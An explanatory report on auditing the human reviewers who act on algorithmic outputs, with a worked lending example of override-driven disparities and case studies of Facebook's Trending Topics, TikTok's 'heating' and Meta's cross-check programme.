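# Auditing human discretion in decisions shared by people and AI

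## How people and models share a decision, and what audits leave out

Lenders, employers, courts and social media companies make many of their decisions about individuals with the help of a statistical model. The model produces a score, a flag or a recommendation, and a person then acts on it. For example, an underwriter reads a credit score and approves or refuses the loan, and a judge sees a risk score before ruling on bail. A *hybrid pipeline* is a decision process in which a model's output and a person's judgment both shape the result. The *reviewer* is any person who acts on the model's output. *Discretion* is the reviewer's freedom under the rules to decide a case in more than one way.

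Organisations audit these processes for unfair treatment. In a typical bias audit, the auditor sorts the model's outputs by sex, race or age and compares how often each group gets the favourable result. Because this covers only the model, the auditor will not see whether reviewers depart from its outputs more readily for one group than for another. Unless someone recorded what the reviewers did, nobody can reconstruct it later.

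### One application, from threshold to training data

Suppose a woman applies online for a personal loan. A model uses her income, debts and payment history to estimate her chance of default. The first human decision about her came before she applied, when someone in the lender's risk department set the *threshold* at 8%. The software recommends approval below that figure and refusal above it. The threshold reflects how much loss the lender is willing to bear. Moving it changes who gets a loan, and can change the balance between groups, even if the model stays the same.

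Her estimate is 9%. The underwriters cannot read every file closely, so a team leader picks borderline cases from the model's ranked list for them to read in full. This is *curation*, a person's choice of which items from a model's list to show, promote or remove. An applicant whose file nobody picks has in effect been refused, though no one would call this a decision.

Her file does get picked, and the underwriter sees that most of the debt on her record belongs to a former husband and approves the loan against the recommendation. A reviewer's decision that differs from the model's recommendation is an *override*. It is a *low-side override* when the reviewer accepts someone the model would refuse, as here, and a *high-side override* when the reviewer refuses someone the model would accept. The underwriter may also have to explain the decision by picking a *reason code*, a fixed label from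 a menu, such as "debt not applicant's own".

Other applicants leave the ordinary route. The lender may grant an *exemption*, for instance by letting the private bank's customers skip the threshold. The underwriter may suspect a forged payslip and choose *escalation*, passing the case to a more senior or specialised person, or to an outside authority such as the police. Deciding how strong a suspicion must be to escalate it also takes discretion. If the lender had refused the woman, she could have made an *appeal*, and someone would have had to judge whether her new evidence was enough to reopen the file.

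The last decision comes two years later, when the lender trains a new model and someone has to label the old cases. That person must decide, for example, whether a borrower who missed three payments and then caught up counts as having defaulted. If the lender uses past approvals as its labels, the new model learns the underwriters' habits. If it uses repayment, it has no label for anyone it refused, a problem known as *selective labels*. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting cycle, in which errors that people miss when they check a model's suggestions become training data, and the next model carries them into later human decisions.

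### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

In the standard bias audit calculation, the auditor first divides the number of people selected from each group by the number who applied, which gives the group's selection rate. The auditor then divides that rate by the rate of the group selected most often to get the *impact ratio*. If 60% of men and 45% of women get an interview, the impact ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

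Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 counts as a sign of adverse impact and a reason to investigate further. It isn't proof by itself, because the groups may differ in ways that matter to the decision, and in a small sample a few cases can move the ratio above or below 0.80.

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted jointly in 1978. The guidelines define a selection procedure broadly enough to include AI screening tools, according to the National Law Review. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on the law, concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination. That July, National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity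 Commission planned to rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Rescission would not change Title VII or its provisions on disparate impact (liability for a practice that is neutral on its face but screens out one group more than another without a business need). For a lender, the rule has only been a benchmark borrowed from employment law, and the calculation stays the same whatever happens to the guidelines.

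### A model that passes and a lender that fails

Suppose a lender receives 5,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. The model recommends, and underwriters decide.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 5,000 | 5,000 | |
| Model would approve | 3,100 (62%) | 2,900 (58%) | 0.94 |
| High-side overrides | −100 | −300 | |
| Low-side overrides | +600 | +150 | |
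| Final approvals | 3,600 (72%) | 2,750 (55%) | 0.76 |

An auditor who tests the model finds a ratio of 0.94 and passes it, while one who tests the lender's final decisions finds 0.76, below the four-fifths line. The model is the same in both audits, so the whole difference comes from 1,150 overrides.

The problem becomes visible when the overrides are split by direction. In group A, underwriters refused 3% of the people the model would have approved and approved 32% of those it would have refused. In group B, the corresponding rates were 10% and 7%. This difference is not obvious from the summary statistics. Underwriters agreed with the model in 88.5% of cases overall, which could seem like a healthy mix of trust and independence. They overrode it 700 times in group A and 450 times in group B, so a manager who looked only at those counts might conclude that group A was treated more harshly.

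Looking at both directions together also matters, because either set of overrides passes by itself. With only the high-side overrides, approvals would have been 3,000 and 2,600, a ratio of 0.87. With only the low-side overrides, they would have been 3,700 and 3,050, a ratio of 0.82.

None of this shows that the underwriters were wrong. Applicants in group A may have sent in documents that resolved the issues the model flagged more often than applicants in group B did. Or underwriters may have asked group A for documents more often, in which case they treated the groups differently. Two further checks can help separate such explanations. An *outcome test* compares how accepted people from different groups turn out. If the accepted borrowers in B repay markedly better than those in A, the underwriters may have held B to a higher standard. A *blind re-review* is a second decision on the same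 case by someone who sees neither the first decision nor the model's output. Both checks need records that an audit of the model alone does not collect.

### Whether a human check protects anyone

Many laws and policies treat the human reviewer as the safeguard. The main psychological reason to doubt that this works is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It leads to errors of omission, as when an underwriter misses a forged payslip because the software didn't flag it, and errors of commission, as when an underwriter rejects an applicant because of a poor score despite bank statements showing that the applicant is solvent.

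Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven demand that human involvement be "meaningful". Green argues that restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to escape by adding a nominal reviewer, and that a right to ask for a human afterwards puts the burden on people who have already been harmed. Giving staff real discretion does not fix these policies either, because people are bad at telling when a model is wrong, and they discount accurate advice and rely on inaccurate advice. Police in London, for example, judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. Explanations of the model's output, a commonly proposed remedy,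 can make people trust wrong recommendations more.

Green concludes from this that if reviewers cannot correct a faulty tool, requiring a reviewer makes the tool look safe without making it safe, and shifts blame onto the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the vendors blamed the operators and the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to deploy such a system bear more of the responsibility than the officers who used it. An agency that trusts a model only when people override it often should improve the model or stop using it.

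People can, however, see things the model cannot. Green acknowledges that public policies have vague and conflicting goals, and that officials need room to fit them to circumstances no rule anticipated. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the example of a welfare claim that is best handed to a person because the claimant's income records contradict the declared income, or because there is hardship that no document shows. The former husband's debt is the same sort of fact. An experiment in which participants see only the fields the model used cannot test this contribution, because it removes the extra knowledge. Green also concedes that an evaluation of a child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of its errors.

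How many errors reviewers catch seems to depend on their attitude to AI and how the task is designed. Beck and colleagues tested this with 2,784 participants, who checked AI-suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. When participants had to supply a correction for each error they flagged, they accepted more wrong suggestions. People sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than people who favoured automation, and bonus pay had no consistent effect. The participants were online workers on a data-extraction task, so the size of the effect among underwriters is unknown. Even so, a form that requires a reason for every disagreement and none for agreement makes disagreeing more work, so it may reduce the overrides it is meant to record.

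Green's evidence refutes the assumption that a reviewer is a safeguard by default, but it does not show that reviewers add nothing. The lender example suggests that asking only whether reviewers help is too coarse. An underwriter who looks into a doubtful debt is doing what defenders of discretion hope for, but if underwriters do so 600 times for group A and 150 times for group B, this real benefit may still be unfairly distributed. Green does not propose removing people from the process. Under Green's alternative, called institutional oversight, an agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that staff can oversee it, and win public approval before using it. The agency would then monitor how staff use the tool, for instance by tracking overrides for racial disparities. Private lenders do not need public approval, but the same tracking would suit them equally well.

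### What effective oversight requires

The EDPS calls oversight *effective* when it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. It adopts four necessary conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs the means to intervene, the information to evaluate the output, the agency to overrule it, and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing risk for the people affected.

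People need more than the option to override an algorithm to exercise discretion. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to change a classification, but they were overworked and had too little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

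Intentions are harder still, because they follow the employer's priorities. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system built to mitigate bias, others from a system without that feature. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A lender could therefore provide the override button, the information and the authority and still end up with a ratio of 0.76.

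The EDPS recommends that audits of human reviewers examine how much they depend on the system's output, whether they should record their own judgment before seeing it, whether the interface and the time allowed support a proper check, and whether training and workplace culture encourage them to challenge it. Its example of dependence is VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, whose recommendations police followed in 95% of cases. That figure could reflect blind deference or a good tool, as the EDPS more or less acknowledges, and the lender's 88.5% is just as ambiguous. The list mostly addresses reviewers who agree too easily. It does not include comparing overrides by group, although the EDPS asks elsewhere that samples for human review make it possible to detect different effects across groups. The list also does not state legal duties, which vary by jurisdiction.

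### How far audits reach beyond the model

Few published audits examine the human reviewer. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, searched for work on AI audits that examine how the parts of a system fit together, including the setting in which people use it. Of 4,259 documents, 58 qualified. Nearly two-thirds of those (65.5%) propose an audit method rather than apply an existing one. Only four (6.9%) assess oversight, which Davis and colleagues define as how clearly an organisation assigns decision-making authority and how people exercise it. Far more (69%) cover technical performance, and some report a model's accuracy as the performance of a system.

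Most of the audits also lack an external, independent auditor, and fewer than 5% of the documents refer to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues also cite Rismani and colleagues, who counted the measures people use to assess responsible AI more generally and found that 57.3% target the model and 3% target the full system.

Some work of the kind the lender needs already exists. Davis and colleagues cite a study of a child-protection algorithm by Moreau, Sinatra and Sekara, which examined how social workers adjusted or kept their own risk scores alongside the algorithm's. But only three of the 58 documents (5.2%) concern finance. The search ended in November 2024 and relied mainly on academic databases, so it probably undercounts what companies do in private, such as a bank's unpublished comparison of its underwriters' overrides by group.

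## Facebook's Trending Topics: editors choosing from an algorithm's list

From 2014 to 2018, Facebook showed users Trending Topics, a short list of news subjects separate from their main feed. After former workers accused the Trending Topics team of keeping conservative stories off the list, Facebook compared how often its reviewers approved conservative and liberal items. It published the results in May 2016, though companies usually keep such comparisons private. Facebook found almost no difference between the two approval rates, but this kind of comparison can be weaker evidence than it seems.

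### How a topic reached the list

Software made the first selection. Facebook (2016) explained in a letter to the US Senate that the software predicted the subject of each post, identified hashtags and detected unusual rises in the number of posts about a subject. Subjects with sharp rises went into a queue. From mid-2014, subjects could also enter the queue through headlines from a set of news sites.

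Contract workers from the consultancy Accenture then went through the queue. The press called them editors or curators, and Facebook called them reviewers. They could do four things with a topic:

- Accept it, and write a short title and description. The guidelines told reviewers to accept any topic that represented a unique real-world event.
- Sideline it, which the team called "blacklisting". Permitted reasons included the lack of a real event (#lunch spikes every day around noon), too few sources, duplication, staleness and a hoax source. The topic could return to the queue 3 to 24 hours later if people were still posting about it.
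- Correct or replace it, which the team called "injection". For example, reviewers changed "Thoroughbred Horse Racing" to "Kentucky Derby".
- Boost it. If five of ten named news outlets led with the story, the reviewer marked it as national, and if all ten did, as major. Either mark made the topic more likely to appear on users' lists, which an algorithm also personalised.

Reviewers sidelined about half of all topics at some point, and in two-thirds of those cases they did so because they saw no real event behind the topic. Facebook stressed that its guidelines limited reviewers' discretion. That is true for a topic like #lunch, which clearly has no real event behind it, but reviewers have to use judgment to decide when a breaking story has enough sources.

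### From the allegations to the closure

On May 9, 2016, the technology site Gizmodo reported claims by former workers that the team routinely suppressed conservative stories and injected others that were not trending. The next day Senator John Thune, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The committee's *Thune Seeks Answers from Facebook on Political Manipulation Allegations* includes his questions. He asked whether Facebook kept a record of each decision to inject or remove a story and, if not, whether anyone could reconstruct those decisions. Any audit of reviewers should start with that question. Thune also asked for a list of every story that reviewers had removed or injected since January 2014.

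Facebook replied on May 23 that it had found no evidence of systematic political bias. In *Response to Chairman John Thune's letter on Trending Topics*, its general counsel, Stretch (2016), summarised the findings for the public and promised refresher training, escalation procedures and an end to the use of outside news outlets to find, validate or rank topics. In its letter to Thune, Facebook also said it would stop letting reviewers sideline a topic because they thought a website unreliable, since this gave them more discretion than the company had intended. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About "Trending Topics" Bias Allegations*, Thune welcomed the reply but said the system relied on human judgment more than Facebook had previously acknowledged.

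In August 2016 Facebook dismissed the contract editors. Nazaryan (2018), in *Is Silicon Valley Silencing Conservatives on Social Media?*, attributes the decision to the outcry. People still checked the topics but no longer wrote descriptions. Within days the list carried a false story that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. Facebook said its review team had mistaken the story for a real event.

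By then the company had committed to dropping its outlet lists and to no longer judging whether sites were reliable. Either safeguard might have stopped the story. Facebook had also just lost its experienced staff, so it's hard to tell which change mattered most. Still, the episode suggests that taking discretion away from reviewers can create errors as well as prevent them. Facebook closed the feature in June 2018, saying people found it less and less useful.

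### Facebook's inquiry as an audit

Facebook's investigators first pulled the logs of more than 600 decisions about subjects that the press had named. Where a reviewer had sidelined a topic, they searched that day's news for a real event behind it and checked whether the topic duplicated one the team had already approved. They also read a selection of messages between the reviewers involved, and interviewed all the current reviewers and a cross-section of former ones. None of those interviewed knew of any ideological bias.

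Checking each decision against the guidelines was a sensible method, but some of the evidence Facebook offered is weaker than it looks. Reviewers had accepted Ted Cruz as a topic more than 160 times and Rand Paul 50 times. A reader can't tell whether those counts are high without knowing how often the software had put these Republican senators in the queue.

The software surfaced the name of Steven Crowder, a conservative comedian, but reviewers never accepted it. In April 2015 one reviewer flagged a Crowder video to colleagues as "news we need", but held it back because the posts attached to the topic weren't yet good enough. Until July 2015 the guidelines barred a topic unless the first 12 posts about it included one from a news organisation, a primary source or a verified account. Facebook conceded that this rule may have blocked or delayed topics that major news organisations did not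 cover. A reviewer who followed the rule with no political motive could therefore have kept out stories that began in small conservative outlets.

Facebook also could not reconstruct reliable logs from before December 2014, so investigators could not review most of the feature's first year. Even for later decisions, they sometimes had to guess at the reason. When reviewers rejected the radio host Glenn Beck or the Drudge Report, a conservative news site, as a topic, Facebook thought the "most likely explanation" was that they had accepted the underlying event instead. A reason code for duplicates, with a field for the topic duplicated, would have shown whether this was true.

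Facebook then compared how reviewers treated liberal and conservative topics, using more than 3,000 decisions from the previous 90 days. It labelled topics by the political affiliations that people posting about them had declared in their profiles. The rates of accepting, blacklisting and boosting were "virtually identical" for liberal and conservative topics. Topics popular across the political spectrum did better than either. Facebook did not publish the rates or the number of topics in each group, so outsiders cannot calculate an impact ratio.

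The 90 days began in February 2016, about seven months after Facebook dropped the 12-post rule, so the comparison could not detect any harm the rule had done. It also did not cover 2014 or 2015.

Facebook admitted that it could not rule out isolated improper actions or unintentional bias, and a team average is a poor way to find either. Suppose 20 reviewers share 3,000 decisions equally, half on conservative topics and half on liberal ones. Nineteen of them accept half of everything, while the other accepts half of the liberal topics but only a third of the conservative ones. The team's acceptance rates are still virtually identical, at 50% for liberal topics and 49% for conservative ones. Facebook had logs of individual decisions but reported no rates by reviewer. Investigators could have used those rates to choose whose decisions to read first, although the rates would not have revealed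 anyone's motive.

### What equal approval rates can show

The larger problem is that the two sets of candidate topics may differ in quality. Suppose the software suggests 1,000 topics from each side, and reviewers approve some of the topics that meet the guidelines and none that don't.

| | Conservative topics | Liberal topics |
|---|---|---|
| In the queue | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Meet the guidelines | 600 | 500 |
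| Approved | 500 | 500 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% |
| Approval rate among those that meet the guidelines | 83% | 100% |

The approval rates are equal, even though reviewers rejected 100 qualifying conservative topics and no qualifying liberal ones. If they had applied the guidelines perfectly, they would have approved 60% of conservative topics and 50% of liberal ones, and an auditor who expected equal rates might have accused them of favouring conservatives.

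Nobody outside Facebook knows whether the real queues differed in this way, but there is some reason to think so. The 90 days fell during a contested Republican presidential primary, and on March 2, 2016 reviewers accepted at least 15 topics about it. They did not accept the Conservative Political Action Conference, which opened that day. Facebook thought this was probably because the other topics already covered the conference's main stories. The primary could have filled the queue with solid conservative stories, in which case a neutral team would have approved conservative topics at a higher rate than liberal ones, and equal rates would suggest bias against conservatives. But it could also have filled the queue with duplicates, and then equal rates would mean that reviewers had been lenient towards conservatives.

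Approval rates also don't reflect what happens before topics reach the queue. If the software surfaces three times as many liberal topics as conservative ones, reviewers who approve half of each will publish three times as many liberal topics. Facebook's software at one time failed to surface subjects that people discussed heavily for a long period, so reviewers added "Ferguson", about the police shooting of Michael Brown in Missouri, by hand. Injected topics like this one don't go through approval, so an auditor has to examine them separately, as Facebook did.

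Reviewers could also delay a topic if one sidelined it in the morning and a colleague accepted it the next day. An auditor who counts only final outcomes would miss this delay, although waiting a day can make a news story worthless. Facebook did not report how long topics from each side waited.

The political labels reflect who was posting about a topic, which is a fair way to test whether reviewers suppressed stories that conservatives cared about. But once many liberals posted about a conservative story, it would have counted as moderate and dropped out of the comparison.

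The result still makes it unlikely that the team had a general practice of rejecting conservative topics in the spring of 2016. If the 3,000 decisions were split evenly between the two sides, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four percentage points. A team-wide practice would have produced a much larger gap, unless a difference between the queues happened to cancel it out.

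A blind re-review of a sample from the queue, including topics that reviewers had sidelined, would have been a better test because it would have let the auditor fill in the last row of the table. Facebook's search of old news reports came close, but the investigators knew the reviewers' decisions and looked only at subjects the press had raised.

### TikTok's heating button

Facebook's reviewers mostly worked from topics that the software proposed. By contrast, Forbes reported in January 2023 that staff at TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance, could choose a video themselves and decide how many views it would get, which they called "heating". Staff enter the number of views they want and the system makes sure the video reaches it, according to The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral*. They often used heating to court influencers and brands.

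Heated videos made up around 1–2% of total daily video views, according to an internal document that Search Engine Land quotes from the Forbes report. TikTok responded, according to eMarketer's *TikTok heating revelation suggests the platform isn’t as algorithmically driven* (2023), that only a few people, all based in the US, could approve promotion in the US. It added that promoted content made up about 0.002% of videos in For You feeds, the app's main stream of recommendations.

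These figures can both be true because one is a share of views and the other a share of videos. If both are right and cover the same market, the average heated video gets 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video. This is a rough estimate, since TikTok's figure may cover only the US. It suggests that heating a tiny share of videos can considerably influence what people watch.

Forbes's sources also described staff who had heated their own or their spouses' accounts, against company policy. The Justice Department (2024) noted that misuse of heating had brought one account more than three million views, in its defense of a law that would ban TikTok in the US unless ByteDance sold it. In March 2023 TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, told Congress that "local teams in various countries" approve heating, KVNU reported. His answer left open who could request it and on what grounds.

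That debate later turned to whether anyone could audit the tool. In testimony to Maryland legislators in 2023, TikTok described a plan for outside inspection of its recommendation code. The code would recommend videos based only on users' behaviour and "established and auditable promotion and filtering decisions", such as featuring World Cup content. The Justice Department replied that reviewing source code could not ensure that staff used heating for harmless commercial purposes. It also argued that no one could tell from the app's output whether a video had spread because Americans liked it, because TikTok's curators thought it newsworthy or because the Chinese government wanted it seen.

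The department was trying to win a case, and its fears about China were partly predictions. Its point about code still holds, because the heating software runs the same way whether an employee promotes posts about a football final or a spouse's posts. By 2024 TikTok openly described promotion as one of its editorial processes, but the department complained that the company still did not disclose which posts it had heated.

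An auditor of heating would have to start from a log of each use that records who requested it, who approved it, the reason and the target number of views. Comparing approval rates would not help, because any video on the platform is a candidate for heating and nobody records a decision not to heat one. The log should also record any connection between the employee and the account, since an employee could give a reason such as "promising creator" for a spouse's account as easily as for a stranger's. Exemption lists such as Meta's cross-check, which gives selected accounts extra human review, need a similar record of who chose each account and why.

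## Meta's cross-check: extra human review for selected accounts

Cross-check is a programme at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that gives some posts extra human review before the company removes them. Meta started it in 2013 to avoid especially serious mistakes, such as wrongly removing a post by a head of government or a large advertiser. The Trending Topics reviewers used their discretion to choose stories, whereas cross-check staff use theirs first to choose whose posts get extra review and then to decide whether those posts break the rules. The post stays up during the review, so even a correct decision to remove it can come too late to stop people from seeing it.

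### How a flagged post stays up

Meta normally removes a post or covers it with a warning screen once software or a moderator finds a violation. If the account is on the cross-check list, the post instead goes into a queue for extra human review. *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published by the Oversight Board in December 2022, gives the fullest public description of that review. The Board is an outside body that Meta created to review its content decisions.

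A regional team that knows the local language and context reviewed the post first. If it agreed that the post broke the rules, a second group, the Early Response Team, reviewed it. This team could apply exceptions that ordinary moderators could not, such as for newsworthy posts, and was the first that could remove the post. It could also consult Meta's lawyers and its policy and communications staff, or pass the case to senior leadership. A post could go through up to five reviews, counting the first. A finding of "no violation" at any stage ended the process and left the post up.

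This rule makes it rare for an innocent post to be removed, but more common for a post that breaks the rules to stay up. Suppose every reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. An innocent post that software has flagged comes down only if two further reviewers both make a mistake, which happens 1% of the time. A post that breaks the rules stays up if either of them makes a mistake, which happens 19% of the time, or 34% with four further reviews. Meta has another system that settles some cases by majority vote. With three voters who are each independently wrong 10% of the time, each kind of error would happen 2.8% of the time.

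In 2021 Meta added a second part to cross-check, which selects posts by risk. An algorithm ranks flagged posts from any account by the sensitivity of the topic, the severity of the penalty, the chance that the flag is a mistake, the predicted reach and the sensitivity of the account. The topic and the account count most, so prominent people have an advantage here too. The two parts worked as follows in 2022:

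| | List-based review | Risk-based review |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for selection | The account is on a list | The algorithm ranks the post highly |
| Extra human review | Guaranteed | Only if reviewers have time |
| If nobody reviews the post | It stays up | Meta applies the original decision after two to four days |
| Share of reviewed posts cleared | 30% to 90%, depending on the period | About 80%, later about 70% |

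The third row matters most. When Meta had too few reviewers, it left up posts from listed accounts but removed posts from ordinary accounts, even though reviewers cleared most of the posts from ordinary accounts that they did check.

Meta also exempted some accounts from particular rules, mostly those on spam and impersonation. These exemptions, called "technical corrections", blocked about a thousand enforcement actions a day. They overrode both human moderators and software, so the Board wanted Meta to audit the blocked actions and the decisions to exempt accounts.

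### Who was on the list

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that cross-check covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020, citing internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had disclosed. Fortune (2021) reported that Facebook had told the Board the system applied to only a "small number of decisions". Both could be literally true, since one figure counts accounts and the other counts decisions, but the Board could hardly have guessed the number of accounts from what Facebook told it. The Journal also found that most posts flagged in the system received no later review, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly has a 'secret elite' of users*. Daily Sabah reported that Andy Stone, a company spokesman, replied that "there aren't two systems of justice" and said the programme was an attempt to guard against mistakes.

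Later counts are hard to compare with the Journal's. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* puts the list at about 660,000 users and entities in October 2021. In *Meta's cross-check list grew 59-fold to 799,000 US accounts by 2025*, Rijo (2026) reports 13,500 US accounts in November 2020 and more than 799,000 in August 2025, based on evidence in a New Mexico lawsuit. A worldwide list of 5.8 million in 2020 is hard to reconcile with a US list of 13,500 that year, so the sources probably counted different things. An auditor would need Meta's definition of a listed account for each date before saying how fast the list grew.

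Meta told the Oversight Board that it listed accounts in six categories:

- governments and civic figures
- people involved in significant world events
- media organisations, businesses and creators
- accounts that moderators had often wrongly penalised
- accounts that posed a legal risk to Meta
- accounts whose content was already under review

Within these categories, Meta considered how senior an executive would have to deal with a mistake, and gave the highest rating to accounts whose owners might complain to the chief executive. Businesses could qualify by how much they spent or earned on Meta's apps. A dedicated team made sure that eligible government officials were on the list, but Meta had no comparable system for journalists or human rights defenders, whose inclusion depended on local staff thinking of them.

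The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users, 20% of the listed accounts and 42% of the posts that went through list-based review. These percentages fit a list that Meta built partly around revenue, which was about 12 times higher per person in those two countries than in Asia-Pacific. The percentages alone don't prove favouritism, since public figures may be more common on Facebook in some countries than in others.

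Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add an account to cross-check. Meta then limited this to a designated group, but in 2022 one person could still add an account without anyone else checking the decision. The Board asked repeatedly to see the list, and after almost five months Meta supplied a version without names. It included little more than each account's type, country and language, and whether Meta considered it civic or a partner. The Board could not use this to check whether a country's dissidents had the same protection as its ministers.

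### Delay and the Neymar post

Meta aimed to finish the regional team's review within 12 to 120 hours, depending on the severity of the suspected violation, but a final decision in list-based review took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days. Meta said the posts that waited longest were those it had ranked as low severity. A few very long waits can also raise an average, so a median would have better shown the typical wait.

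The clearest example of harm involved a much shorter delay. In 2019 the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted a video showing intimate images of a woman without her consent. It stayed up for over a day and was viewed 56 million times on Facebook and Instagram, according to an internal review reported by the Guardian. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It eventually removed the video but left Neymar's account open, although it told the Board that the normal penalty was to disable the account. Meta later announced a deal with Neymar to stream games on Facebook.

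Most people see a post while it is new, so the number of views before removal is a better measure of harm than the number of days. Measured by waiting time, this case would look better than most, because it took a day and the average was five. The video stayed up because Meta had guaranteed a review and had too few people to do it promptly. No reviewer needed to decide that it should stay up that long. As with the delayed Trending Topics, a log of final decisions would not show the harm, so an audit also needs the time of the first flag, the time of each review and the number of views in between.

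### What Meta could not show about accuracy

The Oversight Board asked whether cross-check led to more accurate decisions, which was the programme's purpose. Meta gave the Board no information showing that it tracked this, and could not say whether cross-check decisions were right more or less often than those that went through its ordinary quality controls. Contractors, who had less training and access than employees, made some of the decisions, and Meta did not show that it compared the two groups' accuracy. Meta also had no statistically significant data on whether listed accounts received lighter penalties.

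Meta did measure the *overturn rate*, the share of flagged posts that cross-check reviewers cleared. It called this the system's "efficacy rate" and wanted it to be high. But the rate depends on the reviewers' decisions, so it can't show whether those decisions were right, and lenient reviewers would make the programme look more effective. If reviewers clear 600 of 1,000 flagged posts, the overturn rate is 60% whether all 600 followed the rules or 200 broke the rules and reviewers let them pass because the accounts belonged to important advertisers.

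Meta could run a blind re-review of two random samples of flagged posts, one from listed accounts and one from ordinary accounts, with the names removed. This would show how often each review process had wrongly removed a post and how often it had wrongly left one up. The blinding would be imperfect because reviewers would still recognise some famous faces, and some posts make no sense unless the reader knows who wrote them.

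The Board had asked for relative error rates in May 2021, when it ruled on the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts. In 2022 it repeated the request and asked Meta to publish several other measurements:

- overturn rates for each review team and each category of account
- how often reviewers used the exceptions unavailable to ordinary moderators
- average and median time to a decision, by country and language
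- wrongful removals, with the views the posts would probably have received
- posts that reviewers wrongly left up, with the views they did receive
- views of rule-breaking posts while they waited for review

EU rules have since required platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. The Board's list goes further by covering the human reviewers and the harm caused by waiting for them.

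### Meta's case for the programme

When the Board began its inquiry, Meta was attempting to enforce its content rules about 100 million times a day. Even at 99% accuracy, it would make a million mistakes a day. Meta's examples of posts it wanted to protect included reports by journalists in conflict zones, photographs of breast reconstruction after a mastectomy, and hate speech that its targets had shared to condemn it. Software can easily mistake any of these for a violation. In a large group or on a popular page, one wrongful removal can affect millions of people.

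The risk-based reviews support Meta's argument about error. Reviewers reversed 70% to 80% of the flags they examined, so most of those flags were wrong unless the reviewers were far too lenient. That rate can't be applied to all flags, because the algorithm selects likely mistakes for review.

Meta was also open about its commercial reasons. It told the Board that it would rather leave up too much from these accounts than remove too much, "due to the perception of censorship". The Board accepted that Meta needed a way to prevent mistakes, and that journalists and candidates for office should benefit from it. It objected to choosing the list largely for business reasons and to leaving severe violations visible while they awaited review. Meta's concern about mistakes is a reason for a second review, but not for giving one to an advertiser before a journalist, or for leaving a post like Neymar's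 visible in the meantime.

### Which recommendations Meta accepted

Meta answered the Board's 32 recommendations in March 2023. It said it would carry out 11 fully and 15 in part, consider one further, and take no action on five. It refused to:

- let users apply for a place on the list
- ask listed users for an extra commitment to follow the rules
- mark the accounts of listed politicians, businesses and media organisations publicly
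- tell people who reported a listed account's post that a special procedure applied
- publish how many views rule-breaking posts received while awaiting review

Meta argued that marking accounts would make them targets for attackers and encourage abuse of the system. That is a reasonable concern about naming accounts, but it doesn't apply to publishing a total number of views. On the total, Meta said only that it already published how common harmful content was on its platforms and would not go into more detail.

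Meta's labels "fully" and "in part" don't reliably show how much it agreed to do. The Board wanted more than one employee to approve each addition to the list. Meta said this would take too many staff away from urgent work and offered yearly audits and quality checks instead, but it still labeled the recommendation "in part". It listed access for outside researchers under "fully", although it promised only to evaluate possible solutions. It did commit to clearing the backlog and publishing an annual report on cross-check, but didn't say which measurements the report would contain.

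What Meta did next is harder to establish. It published a description of the system, said it audited most of the list every year, and created a form for users who don't want to be on the list, though it won't tell them whether they are on it. Its public explanation, updated in November 2024, still had the October 2021 count of accounts. According to Rijo, Mark Zuckerberg said in a deposition for the New Mexico case that he had not seen the list and was not sure whether Meta had adopted the Board's recommendations.

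### Human review since 2025

Meta announced in January 2025 that its software would focus on illegal content and severe violations, and that it would wait for a user's report before acting on less serious ones. Posts flagged for minor violations had made up much of the cross-check backlog. The change probably reduced the number entering the programme, but Meta's announcement gave no figures for it.

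In a larger change, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June 2026, and Meta aimed to reach at least 90% in some violation categories by the end of the year, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). Some employees warned that the change was too fast and had too little oversight. Meta said the models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. To calculate those figures, Meta must have a way to judge whether a decision was right, and it could use the same method to compare cross-check with ordinary moderation.

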